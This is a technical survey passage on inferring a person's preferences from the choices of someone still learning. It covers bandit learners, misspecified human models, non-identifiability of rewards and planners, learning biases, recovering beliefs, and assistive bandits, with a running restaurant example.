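Suppose there are ten genres, and the viewer plans to watch one film from each in random order. After five films, there is a 50 per cent chance that their favourite genre is among the five they have tried. But suppose an observer assumes that the viewer picks their favourite genre 95 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. This observer will think each watched genre is 171 times as likely to be the favourite as each unwatched one, and will be 99.4 per cent sure that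 the favourite is among the five watched.

The observer could notice that something is wrong, since a viewer of the assumed kind would pick five different genres in a row only about once in 70,000 times. The observer could not tell this from a single curious choice. The UCL learner in the earlier example picked arm B, with an estimate of 0.3, over arm A, with an estimate of 0.6, because they had tried B only once. An observer who assumes 5 per cent errors counts that pick as 19-to-1 evidence for B, although the learner thought A was better at the time. The observer also cannot correct for this by subtracting a standard allowance for curiosity, because people in some bandit experiments avoided the arms they knew least about.

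### A test on simulated learners

Chan and colleagues measured how much this mistake worsens inference in the inverse bandit problem. They simulated learners on a task with four arms, yes-or-no rewards and uniform priors. The observer saw five of the learner's choices but none of the rewards, and inferred each arm's average reward twice, once with the correct model of the learner and once assuming the learner was noisily optimal with ε = 0.1.

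The score is the logarithm of the posterior density at the true averages. A uniform prior has a density of 1 everywhere, so it scores 0. A negative score means that the observer would have scored higher by ignoring the choices.

| Actual chooser | Correct model | Assumed noisily optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.49 | −0.23 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| Thompson sampling | 0.02 | −0.23 |
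| Upper credible limit | 0.03 | −0.30 |
| Gittins index | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Noisily optimal | – | 1.55 |

The correct model did better for all five learners. In the text, Chan and colleagues list epsilon-greedy and Thompson sampling as the cases where the wrong model did worse than the prior. In their figures, it also did worse than the prior for the UCL learner, which has the lowest score of all.

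For Thompson sampling and UCL, even an observer with the correct model learns almost nothing and stays close to the prior. This UCL learner has a softmax temperature of 4, so it would pick the better-scoring of two arms only 53 per cent of the time if their scores differed by half a point. Five such choices contain hardly any information, but an observer with the wrong model treats them as the decisions of someone who already knows which arm is better.

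The sizes of the scores are less reliable than their order. Chan and colleagues approximated the posteriors by random sampling, and an exact calculation seems to give the wrong model a lower score. In 7.5 per cent of cases, a win-stay-lose-shift learner starts on an inferior arm, gets four rewards in a row and so picks it five times. An observer who assumes noisily optimal choice scores −16.7 in these cases. In another 4.5 per cent, the learner leaves the first arm at once and picks a second, also inferior, four times in a row, for a score of −9.4 or lower. Even if the observer were exactly right in all other cases, the average could not be higher than about −0.45, but the average in the table is 0.13. The sampling may have smoothed over the most extreme errors, in which case the published figures understate the harm.

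### Temptation and closed restaurants

People can be wrong about things other than their own tastes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) models people who hold false beliefs or give in to temptation. These people choose by a softmax rule and discount the future hyperbolically, dividing the value of anything d steps away by 1 + kd. A "naive" person doesn't foresee that their priorities will change as they get closer to something tempting, while a "sophisticated" person does. The observer infers the person's tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise together.

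To see how temptation misleads an observer, suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to someone and a doughnut is worth 6, with k = 1. The doughnut shop is four steps away, and the café is two steps past it. At the start, the café meal has a discounted value of 10/7, or 1.43, and the doughnut 6/5, or 1.2, so the person sets out for the café. At the door of the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 6 and the café meal 10/3, or 3.33, so a naive person goes in. A sophisticated person may take a longer route that avoids the shop.

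Evans and colleagues gave their model three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once, by the longer route. The model assigned a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. A model that left out temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts and could account for the café trip only as noise.

Evans and colleagues then showed the same trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54 per cent) thought the person preferred the café. They take this as support for their model. They give a margin of 7 points as a 95 per cent interval, but that looks like a single standard error for a sample of this size; the 95 per cent interval would run from about 40 to 68 per cent. The result shows that many people don't just count visits, but it doesn't show that most people would think the person preferred the café.

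False beliefs can also explain a person's choice. Someone who walks past a closed noodle shop and ends up at the café may have wanted noodles and not known the shop was closed. The model allows for this explanation. When 71 participants explained a single trip in their own words, without being told what the walker knew, they mentioned false beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation.

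This approach assumes a view of what counts as a preference. Evans and colleagues treat the undiscounted value as the real preference, so the person who buys the doughnut acts against their own tastes. That is plausible for their example of a smoker who wishes to quit, but someone who enjoys a doughnut on impulse might reasonably say that they wanted it. The trips alone can't show which view is right, and the participants' guesses don't independently measure what the walker valued. Evans and colleagues call for a better standard than human judgement.

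### Misunderstanding how actions work

A person may also know what they want but behave oddly because they misunderstand their controls. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, simulated a user on a 7 × 7 grid who had the four direction buttons mixed up, so that pressing "left", for example, moved them down. The user chose sensibly given what they thought the buttons did. Standard inference, which assumes that the user understands the buttons, failed to recover the rewards.

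Reddy and colleagues' solution was to start with tasks whose goals the observer already knew. Without a known goal, the observer can't tell whether a user who presses "left" wants to go left, or wants to go down and has the buttons confused. If the observer knows that the user wants to go left, it can infer what the user thinks each button does from the ones they press. It can then use those beliefs to infer the rewards in new tasks, and in the simulation this worked well. A rival method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. The equivalent for the diner would be to watch them choose among dishes whose value to them the observer already knows, which is seldom possible when the observer is trying to learn the diner's tastes.

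The researchers also tested 12 people on a video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. The players' actions suited a slower version of the game better than the real one, as if the players underestimated gravity. When a program used the slower version to infer what players intended, then issued commands to achieve it in the real game, they landed successfully more often (F(1, 11) = 109.58) and crashed less often (F(1, 11) = 126.33). Both changes were about three times as large as their standard deviation across players.

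Reddy and colleagues take this as a sign that they estimated the players' beliefs accurately. But the assistance also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, which might help anyone with slow reactions, regardless of their beliefs about gravity. The researchers also mention that people may know the true physics but plan with a simplified version because it takes less effort.

Their method assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed while being observed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that earlier work on people who choose imperfectly, including that of Evans and of Reddy, generally assumes that the way a person chooses doesn't change over time. Such models suit a player with a fixed misconception about gravity better than a newcomer whose beliefs change with every landing.

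### When mistakes are informative

A systematic mistake can reveal more about someone's preferences than a perfect choice would, if the observer knows what kind of mistake it is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give an example from simulated driving. A far-sighted driver merged into traffic in much the same way whichever of four sets of preferences they had. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by going off the road, while one who cared less about it merged normally, so an observer who knew the driver was short-sighted could infer whether they cared a lot about speed.

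They measured how much the observer learned from the driving. Identifying one of four equally likely sets of preferences with certainty requires log 4 (1.386) units of information. The observer gained 0.004 units when the driver planned seven steps ahead, 0.562 at five steps, and 0.696 at three, which is about as much as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

Random errors can also help an observer infer preferences. If someone always orders the better of two dishes, the observer learns only which one is better. A person who knows both dishes and follows a softmax rule with a temperature of 1 orders the better one 73 per cent of the time if the gap in value is 1 and 95 per cent of the time if it is 3, so the observer can infer the size of the gap from how often the person makes mistakes. Chan, Critch and Dragan prove that in some problems an observer can learn nothing about a person's rewards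 from perfectly rational behaviour but can identify them completely from softmax behaviour. The proof assumes that the observer knows the exact probability of each choice, and in practice estimating those probabilities accurately takes a great many observations.

A broader simulation covered eight kinds of bias on 20 random decision problems, each with 64 possible reward functions. For seven of the eight, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, at least one strength of the bias made the person's behaviour more informative than rational behaviour. Many other strengths made it less informative, so the result shows only that biases can help.

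The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan, Critch and Dragan assumed softmax choice for people with other biases, inference could be worse than keeping the prior, and the loss from this wrong assumption was far larger than the differences between biases. For example, a short-sighted walker may take a small reward nearby because they do not look far enough ahead to see a larger one. An observer who assumes the walker saw both concludes that the walker values the small one nearly as much.

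But the model did not have to be exact. Knowing the type of bias but not its strength was often enough to beat the softmax assumption, and a model that mistook one form of short-sightedness for another often beat it too. This gives some reason to hope that a roughly correct model of learning would be better than no model, but these simulations do not test that, because none of the eight biases involves learning.

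### How much a small error matters

Nobody has a perfect model of how people choose, so it matters how much errors in the model affect the inferred rewards. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that small errors in the model can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards.

Their example is a bandit with a continuous range of arms. The arms could be levels of spice from 0 to 1, with θ, also between 0 and 1, measuring how much a diner likes spice. The diner orders level 0.8 once, and an observer who assumes softmax choice infers that they like spicy food. But suppose diners with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than the softmax rule predicts to order within a tiny interval around 0.8. If the interval is narrow enough, this model is almost identical to softmax overall, but under it the same order suggests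 that the diner hardly likes spice at all.

The example is contrived, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge, because the peculiarity lies exactly where the observer happens to look. They also prove a more encouraging result for models in which the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. This roughly means that an option that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises cannot become more attractive again as it rises further. In that case

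expected squared error in the inferred rewards ≤ (2/c) × D

where c measures how strong the concavity is and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between how the person behaves and how the model predicts they will behave. Halving D halves the limit on the error.

The limit can be very loose. Hong and colleagues bound D for a person who discounts the future more steeply than the observer assumes. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount factor of 0.99 and a true one of 0.9, their formula gives a bound of 720. But D cannot exceed 4.6 if the model gives every action at least a 1 per cent chance. The theorem is a reason to expect better models to give better inferences, but it gives little indication of how large the error will be in a particular case.

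It also does not cover the noisily optimal chooser in the example with dishes A and B. That chooser's probability of ordering B is constant except for a jump from 0.05 to 0.95 where B becomes the better dish, so the logarithm of that probability is not strongly concave.

Hong and colleagues found in simulations that the error in the inferred rewards shrank along with the error in the model, both for short-sighted people and for people with false beliefs about how their actions work. They found the same when they trained a program to imitate ten people playing the landing game and gradually moved the observer's model towards the imitation. They also simulated people who were "still learning" by stopping a program's training early. But these simulated players were beginners rather than learners, because each stayed at one level of skill while the observer watched. Their choices also did not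 depend on rewards that the observer could not see.

*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a system that infers rewards from a person's comparisons between pairs of event sequences. The system cannot see the hidden state, such as what the person currently believes, so it estimates it from observations using an imperfect model of how the state changes. The paper's bound on the error in the inferred rewards has separate terms for sampling error and for errors in the estimated state, plus a third term from a technical correction that keeps the calculation stable. More comparisons reduce the sampling error but do not remove the error from a fixed faulty model.

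Errors in the estimated state can also build up, because each estimate starts from the last. Zolnouri and Cayci show that they stay bounded on average if

α = (1 − κ₁)(4 − 3κ₂) < 1

κ₁ measures how quickly the hidden state stops depending on its past, from 0 for not at all to 1 for immediately, and κ₂ measures how similar the observations from different states are. With κ₁ = 0.5 and κ₂ = 0.8, α is 0.8, and the accumulated error is at most 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the error that a single step introduces.

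This condition is easier to meet when the diner has a poor memory. Here the hidden state is what the diner remembers of past meals. If they remember only the last one, their next state depends only on the new meal, so κ₁ is 1, α is 0 and old errors disappear at once. If they remember every meal, two diners with different pasts still have different memories after eating the same meal, so κ₁ is 0, α is at least 1, and there is no guarantee that an early mistake about what the diner believes will ever fade.

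## What a learner's choices can reveal in principle

To infer a diner's tastes from their orders, an observer needs a model of how the diner chooses. The observer can't infer that model from the orders alone, even with an unlimited record of them. An observer who adds assumptions about how the diner learns may be able to infer the favourite dish, the value of every dish, or only the diner's current beliefs about the dishes, depending on the assumptions.

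### Tastes and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by two unknowns. The reward function R contains what the person wants. The planner p is the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour, so it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour π in every situation, so that further observation is no help. The observer then looks for a pair with

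p(R) = π

Any reward function R can be paired with a planner p that produces the learner's policy π, because p may ignore R and always produce π. For example, a diner who orders soup every night may like soup and choose well, dislike soup and choose as badly as possible, or have no preferences and order soup by reflex.

Learners have the same problem. In the earlier example, a win-stay-lose-shift diner ordered A, B, B, B, B, which made the odds 14 to 1 that B pleases them more often. Now suppose the diner seeks out bad meals, repeating a dish when it disappoints and switching when it pleases. The same orders are just as probable as before, but the odds are now 14 to 1 that A pleases them more often.

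An assistant who does not know which pair is right has no safe option either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the assistant does, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. If the assistant must serve one of two dishes, each worth between −1 and 1, the wrong choice can mean a loss of 2. Flipping a coin limits the expected loss to 1, and no other rule guarantees a smaller one.

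Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair (p, R). A pair that fits must contain enough information to generate π, so no such pair can be much simpler than π. But some useless pairs are hardly more complex than π. One is the reflex with no tastes, and another is a person who maximises a reward of 1 for doing whatever they do. Any sensible pair (p, R) also has a reversed twin (−p, −R), a person who wants the opposite and pursues it backwards, and the twin's program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

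The proof requires a programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that the sensible pair is much longer than the useless ones. The sensible pair would have to specify, for example, exactly how much an irrelevant number changes what someone will pay for chocolate, and why the effect is smaller for wine. These details do not follow from π, because people's judgements about what counts as irrational differ between cultures and depend on how the question is framed.

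People might really contain something like tastes and a way of pursuing them. If so, the shortest program for π would compute it from the sensible pair, and a search for short programs would find that pair first. This would refute the unproved part of the argument, but the useless pairs would still need only a few extra instructions. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so ten extra bits would favour the sensible pair by about 1,000 to 1. However, the number of bits depends on the programming language, and in a language built around minimising, the reversed twin could be shorter than the sensible pair.

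Better predictions can't show which of these pairs is correct, because they all predict the same behaviour. A later post that builds on the argument, *preferences as an instinctive stance*, adds that we attribute preferences to people to satisfy those preferences, rather than to predict what people will do.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which tastes are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. People must share many of these, since they often agree about when someone is acting irrationally. One such assumption is that a diner goes back to a dish because they liked it. Every model of learning described so far relies on something similar.

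### Learning biases from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) investigated how well an observer can infer people's preferences while assuming little about their biases. They simulated people walking on 14 × 14 grids with rewards or penalties on seven squares. Some of the people planned well, while others gave in to temptation, looked only a short way ahead or misjudged the risk of slipping. They simulated each type with and without softmax noise. The observer trained a neural network to imitate how a person planned, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce that person's behaviour.

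The experiments tested two methods. With "known rewards", the observer knew the rewards on 7,000 of 8,000 grids, learned how the person planned there, and used this to infer the rewards on the other 1,000. With a "sensible start", the observer knew none of the rewards but assumed that the person's planning was close to optimal. It first trained the network on simulated perfect planners, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together. Both methods assume that a person plans in the same way on similar grids.

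The table gives the reward that someone could earn by planning with the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Observer's model of the person | Average of 12 types | Good planner | Tempted, naive planner | Good planner with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 86.4 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes softmax noise | 79.7 | 73.9 | 74.4 | 90.7 |
| Network, learned with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.1 | 91.4 |
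| Network, learned from a sensible start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 87.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact planning, no biases | 71.9 | 98.1 | 96.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. But learning it failed almost completely with neither known rewards nor a sensible starting point. One would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because nothing then distinguishes a person who seeks rewards from one who avoids them.

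The last row gives less support for learning biases. An exact planning model with no biases did better than either learned network for all six types of people without noise, including the five biased ones. For the biased types, the network's inaccuracy did more harm than ignoring the bias. Noise usually reversed the result, in some cases drastically. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the time being, observers need a compromise between flexible learning and explicit assumptions about known biases.

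A person who is still learning about a restaurant behaves differently on the tenth visit than on the first, so an observer would have to assume that the person's learning rule stays fixed while their behaviour changes. In principle, the observer could learn that rule from slot-machine games with known payments and then apply it to the person's choices in the restaurant. But Witte and colleagues found that how people explore in one such game is a poor guide even to how they explore in another.

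### What exploration gives away

Changes in behaviour can also help the observer. Stuart Russell asked in 1998 whether an observer could infer someone's reward function while they were still learning, not only afterwards. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) made this a separate research problem in *Learning from a Learner*. They assume the learner's behaviour improves over time, and try to recover the rewards well enough for the observer to outperform the learner.

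Each improvement a learner makes is evidence of what the learner wants. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020), the observer sees a series of the learner's policies, with examples of behaviour from each, and looks for a reward function that explains the step from one to the next. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024), the observer doesn't see the policies and must first estimate them from the learner's actions. The method assumes that the learner improves by small gradient steps of a known size. A diner provides much less information, because they produce a single sequence of orders and their step size is unknown.

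*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2022) studies this harder case in bandit tasks. The observer sees one learner's choices but none of the rewards, and estimates each arm's average reward. Adding the same amount to every average would not change how a typical learner behaves, so from the choices alone the observer can only estimate the gaps between averages. Guo and colleagues therefore also tell the observer the best arm's average, but not which arm it is.

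They first prove a limit that holds for every learner and every method of estimation. Take a menu of yes-or-no dishes whose averages all lie between 1/4 and 3/4, and let N be the number of times the learner orders a particular inferior dish. There is always a second menu such that, on at least one of the two,

expected error in that dish's average ≥ (1/16) · min(1/√E[N], 1)

The second menu is necessary because an observer could guess the right value for the first by luck and have no error. The limit exists because even an observer who saw every reward could not estimate a dish's average reward precisely from a few meals, and an observer who sees only the orders can do no better. With 100 orders the limit is about 0.006, well below the error of about 0.04 that typically comes from averaging 100 visible yes-or-no rewards.

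The limit matters most for efficient learners, who soon stop ordering inferior dishes. Halving the limit takes four times as many orders of the inferior dish. If the number of those orders, N, grows in proportion to log T, where T is the number of visits, then the visits must increase from T to T⁴, since 4 log T = log T⁴. That means going from a thousand visits to a trillion. If the learner explores more, so that N grows like T^0.25, about 256 times as many visits are enough.

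### Reading the gaps from a known learner

If the observer knows the learner's algorithm, Guo and colleagues show how to come close to this limit. One of their learners tries all the remaining dishes in turn and drops a dish for good once its average falls far enough below the best one. The drop happens when the difference reaches 2√(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times the learner has tried each remaining dish. An observer who sees when a dish disappears can therefore estimate its gap as

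gap ≈ 2√(2 log T / n)

The learner takes longer to reject a dish that is nearly as good as the best. With 10,000 visits planned and rewards between 0 and 1, the estimated gap from the best dish is 0.86 for a dish the learner drops after 100 tries and 0.43 for one it drops after 400.

A learner who uses upper confidence bounds never drops a dish for good, but the observer can use the last time they order the curry before going back to the soup. The two scores must be nearly equal around then, so the curry's larger bonus must make up for its lower estimate:

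gap ≈ √(2 log T / n_curry) − √(2 log T / n_soup)

If the learner has ordered the curry 100 times and the soup 6,400 times, the bonuses are 0.43 and 0.05, and the estimated gap is 0.38. For both kinds of learner, the error shrinks at the same rate as the lower limit, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations with two arms, the observer's squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the learner's regret, so learners who ordered the worse dish more often revealed more about their tastes.

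The timing of the choices is essential here. A good learner orders an inferior dish a number of times roughly proportional to log T/Δ², where Δ is its gap. Guo and colleagues show that if an observer estimates Δ from the number of orders alone, the error does not shrink to zero, however long the observer watches. An observer who knows the general form of the algorithm, but not the constant in the learner's bonus, can still recover the gaps up to a common scale and conclude, say, that the curry falls twice as far short of the soup as the stew does.

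Low regret alone does not guarantee even that. Suppose a diner orders at random for the first T^(2/3) visits and then orders the dish with the best average every time. This diner is consistent, but the early orders do not depend on the rewards, and the later ones reveal only which dish had the best average.

Conversely, a learner can be inefficient and still reveal a lot. If each meal either pleases a diner or doesn't, a diner who follows win-stay-lose-shift orders the same dish on the next visit if it pleased them and a different one if it didn't. So if they order soup 100 times and have it again on the next visit 70 times, it pleased them 70 times. Such a diner keeps trying every dish indefinitely, so the observer's estimates of all of them keep improving. This helps to explain why win-stay-lose-shift was the most informative kind of learner in Chan and colleagues' simulation of five choices.

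The estimators for efficient learners probably would not work on people. They assume a learner who always picks the option with the highest score, whereas the UCL model of human choice adds softmax noise. With this noise, the diner's last order of curry may be a random error made when the scores were far apart. Guo and colleagues leave randomised learners as an open problem.

### Guarantees with less knowledge of the learner

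Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask what an observer can recover from a learner's choices without knowing the learner's exact algorithm. They consider two broad kinds of learner, both with rewards that do not vary from one try to the next. They do not resolve the case of random rewards.

A learner is called no-regret, or consistent, if its total regret after T rounds is at most some f(T), where f(T)/T falls to zero as T grows. The learner can use any method that achieves this.

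A Boltzmann learner applies a softmax rule with a fixed temperature, 1/β, to their current estimates R̂ₜ. The errors in these estimates must satisfy

Σₜ maxₐ |R̂ₜ(a) − R(a)| ≤ f(T)

where R(a) is the true reward of arm a and f grows no faster than some power of T below 1. Because the temperature is fixed, this learner is not consistent.

An observer can track a no-regret learner's favourite by predicting that the best dish is the one the learner ordered last time. These predictions repeat the learner's orders one visit late. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, serving the predicted dish every time loses at most 1 + f(T), where the extra 1 covers the first visit, when there is no order to copy. The observer's average loss therefore falls to zero along with the learner's.

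The observer still cannot tell from this whether tonight's order is the favourite or an experiment. If they have to name one dish at the end, the most frequent order is a safer choice than tonight's. With K dishes, the diner has ordered it at least T/K times in T visits, so its gap from the favourite is at most K · f(T)/T. For four dishes, a thousand visits and a total regret of at most 50, the most frequent order is at most 0.2 worse than the favourite.

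The values of the other dishes may remain unknown. Suppose the diner orders soup every time and has no regret. With three dishes, the values could be 1 for soup and 0 for the other two, or 1/3 for all three. These two lists are 0.82 apart in straight-line distance, so any estimate must be at least 0.41 away from one of them, however many orders we observe. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can recover all the values from every no-regret learner, or even predict what a softmax chooser with the same tastes would choose.

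Guo and colleagues recover values from learners with low regret, but they assume that the observer knows the rule by which the learner gives up on a dish. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, who assume only that the learner does well. A learner can do well without revealing anything about the dishes they avoid.

### Turning frequencies into values

A Boltzmann learner does reveal all the values, because the frequency of softmax errors depends on the size of the gaps. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' averaging estimator takes the share of orders s(a) that went to each dish, and reverses the softmax rule:

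estimated value of a = (1/β) · [log s(a) − average of log s over all dishes] + constant

The constant fixes the average level, which an observer cannot infer from choices. Suppose β is 1 and a diner has ordered soup 60 times, curry 30 times and stew 10 times. The logarithms of the shares are −0.51, −1.20 and −2.30, with an average of −1.34. Compared with the average dish, the soup is worth 0.83 more, the curry 0.14 more and the stew 0.96 less. The observer needs to know β to estimate these gaps correctly. If they assume that β is 1 when it is really 2, every estimated gap is twice its true size, though the ranking is still correct.

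The estimator ignores learning and treats every order as equally good evidence, as if the diner had known the menu from the start. This makes it wrong early on, but the error fades if the diner's estimates converge. Suppose the diner chooses among the three dishes with equal probability on the first 30 visits, and after that with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which make the true gap between soup and stew 1.79. After 100 visits the expected counts are 52, 31 and 17, which give an estimated gap of 1.12. After 3,000 visits they are 1,792, 901 and 307, and the estimated gap is 1.76.

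The proof covers only the time after the diner has ordered every dish at least once, because the logarithm of a zero share is infinite. From then on, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any dish's value after t orders is at most

(2/βm) · √(2 log(2KT/δ) / t) + f(t)/(m · t)

where m is the smallest share or eventual choice probability of any dish. The first term comes from estimating probabilities from a limited number of orders, and the second from the diner's own errors. Both fall to zero, but slowly if the diner hardly ever orders some dish. In the example, with m at 0.1 and δ at 0.05, the first term alone is 1.85 after 3,000 orders, more than the gap itself. After 300,000 orders it is 0.22. The estimates in the example were much better than this limit, so the theorem mostly offers reassurance about the very long run.

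It also depends on the noise being softmax. An epsilon-greedy diner eventually orders all the inferior dishes equally often, even if some are much better than others. The averaging estimator would therefore rate these dishes as equally good, and watching for longer would not correct the error.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues conjecture that for a Boltzmann learner some estimator can also predict the eventual choice probabilities with a total error, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, that grows no faster than β√(KT). They make a similar conjecture for tasks in which the best action depends on the situation. The averaging result already implies that the average of this error falls to zero once the diner has tried everything, but its bound on that average becomes useless when m is tiny. The conjectures would remove that weakness, but nobody has proved them yet.

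### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) instead try to recover how much better the learner currently believes one arm to be than another. These believed gaps determine what the learner does next, and an observer can estimate them even while the learner's beliefs are still far from the truth.

The method works for learners who choose at random with probabilities that depend on their beliefs, as in Thompson sampling. With more than two arms, the probabilities of a Thompson sampler have no simple formula that one could reverse, so Petriconi and colleagues use a close relative. If the learner's belief about arm a has mean μₐ and standard deviation σₐ, they pick it with probability

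qₐ = v((μₐ − c)/σₐ)

where v is an S-shaped function, such as the cumulative normal distribution, and c is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer does not see μ or c. But with Gaussian beliefs, σ depends only on the prior uncertainty, the variability of the rewards and the number of times the learner has picked each arm, so an observer who knows the first two can calculate it. If the observer also knows the choice probabilities, they can reverse v for each arm to obtain zₐ = (μₐ − c)/σₐ. The unknown c then cancels from the difference between two arms:

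believed gap = μ(soup) − μ(curry) = z(soup) · σ(soup) − z(curry) · σ(curry)

Suppose the prior variance and the reward variance are both 1, and the diner has eaten soup 15 times and curry 3 times. The posterior standard deviations are then 1/√16 = 0.25 for soup and 1/√4 = 0.5 for curry. If the diner orders soup with probability 0.8, the values of z are 0.84 and −0.84, and the diner believes that soup is better by 0.84 × (0.25 + 0.5) = 0.63. This answer depends on having the right rule, since the same probability would imply a believed gap of only 0.47 if the diner were a Thompson sampler.

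The inversion becomes unstable when the learner is almost certain to order one dish. If the observer overestimates the probability of soup as 80.9 per cent when it is 80, the inferred gap rises by about 0.02. Overestimating 99 per cent as 99.9, an error of the same size, raises the inferred gap from 1.74 to 2.32. The observer can therefore tell that a diner who orders soup almost every time believes it is better, but can hardly tell by how much.

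The observer also has to estimate the learner's probability of choosing each arm, which a single choice does not reveal. Petriconi and colleagues suggest watching learners who make a batch of choices before they update their beliefs, and estimating each probability from that arm's share of the batch. Accurate estimates require long batches. With four arms and 20 batches of 1,000 choices, their formula guarantees that all the estimated probabilities are within 6.4 percentage points of the truth, with 95 per cent confidence. Few people would make a thousand everyday choices, such as what to eat, without updating their beliefs. Petriconi and colleagues mention the alternative of fitting a model in which the probabilities change gradually, but the observer then has to assume how they change.

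The method was tested on simulated learners with four arms, which had averages of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Larger batches gave better estimates of the probabilities but slowed learning. Another test gave the observer the exact probabilities and applied the inversion to three learners with different rules, including Thompson sampling. The believed gaps came out wrong, as expected, but the average error across the scored rounds levelled off.

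Petriconi and colleagues scored only the easiest rounds, those in which the learner picked something other than their most frequent arm and both arms had a probability of at least 40 per cent. Neither arm could be above 60 per cent, so the learner was almost undecided between them. Their overall measure counts every other round as an error of zero. It fell towards zero as the learners settled down, mostly because fewer rounds were scored, not because the inversion improved.

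An observer who recovers a learner's beliefs may still be able to work out the rewards. Suppose the diner in the example eats a fourth curry, and the believed gap falls from 0.63 to 0.43. The learning rate for that meal is 1/5, so the meal must have been 1.0 better than the diner expected. An observer who could track every such change would in effect see all the rewards. But the same calculation multiplies errors by five, so a mistake of 0.1 in one of the gaps becomes a mistake of 0.5 in the reward.

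The observer also can't learn how much the diner would like a meal they never eat. If the diner underrates curry so confidently that they never order it, an observer who recovers this belief perfectly still can't tell whether the diner would prefer curry if they tried it.

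## Assisting a person who is still learning

Unlike someone who only watches, an assistant who chooses a diner's dishes affects what the diner learns and therefore what they ask for later. Chan and colleagues model this situation as an assistive bandit. They prove that an assistant can help several kinds of learner without seeing any rewards, and that some people who learn badly on their own are very easy to help.

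### Who proposes, who decides and who sees the reward

Each round of the assistive bandit has three steps.

1. The person proposes an arm, based on the arms the assistant has pulled so far and the rewards they gave.
2. The assistant pulls an arm, which may be a different one. It knows all the proposals and all the arms it has pulled, but none of the rewards.
3. The person sees which arm the assistant pulled and receives the reward.

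In the restaurant, the diner asks for soup, the waiter may bring curry instead, and only the diner knows whether the dish was good. Both want the diner to eat well, so regret depends on the dishes the waiter brings, and the request itself adds none.

The assistant can always copy the person's proposals, so a well-designed assistant never leaves the person worse off on average. But all its information about the rewards comes through the person. If the person starts out ignorant, the two together can't do better than an optimal learner who sees every reward. The assistant can therefore add at most the difference between how well the person would do alone and how well that optimal learner would do.

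The diner learns only about the dishes the waiter brings. If the waiter always brings soup, the diner never finds out about the curry, and their later proposals reflect that ignorance. Each of the waiter's choices therefore affects both tonight's meal and how informative the diner's future proposals will be.

### Help that only requires counting

The easiest person to help is one who already knows the menu. Suppose they propose each dish i with a fixed probability fᵢ, independently on every visit, and propose the best dish most often, with probability f*. The assistant serves whichever dish they have proposed most often so far. It goes wrong only if, by chance, an inferior dish has had at least as many proposals as the best one. By a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far an average is likely to stray, the probability of this after t visits is at most exp(−t(√f* − √fᵢ)²). These probabilities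 shrink so fast that their sum over all visits is finite, which gives

expected regret ≤ Σ Δᵢ / (√f* − √fᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the inferior dishes and Δᵢ is the gap between dish i and the best one. With four dishes, f* = 0.925, probabilities of 0.025 for the others and gaps of 1, the total regret is at most 4.6, however often the diner comes back. If the diner is so erratic that f* is only 0.30 and the others are about 0.233, the limit rises to about 720, but it is still finite. A learner's regret, by contrast, has to keep growing at least logarithmically.

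For a person who is still learning, Chan and colleagues prove a weaker result. They assume that the diner is "noisily greedy", which means proposing the dish with the best average so far more often than any other. Such a diner may never try a dish again after one bad meal. To fix this, the assistant sets aside some visits to serve each dish in turn, whatever the diner proposes. These visits become rarer but never stop. On all other visits, the assistant serves the dish the diner has proposed most often.

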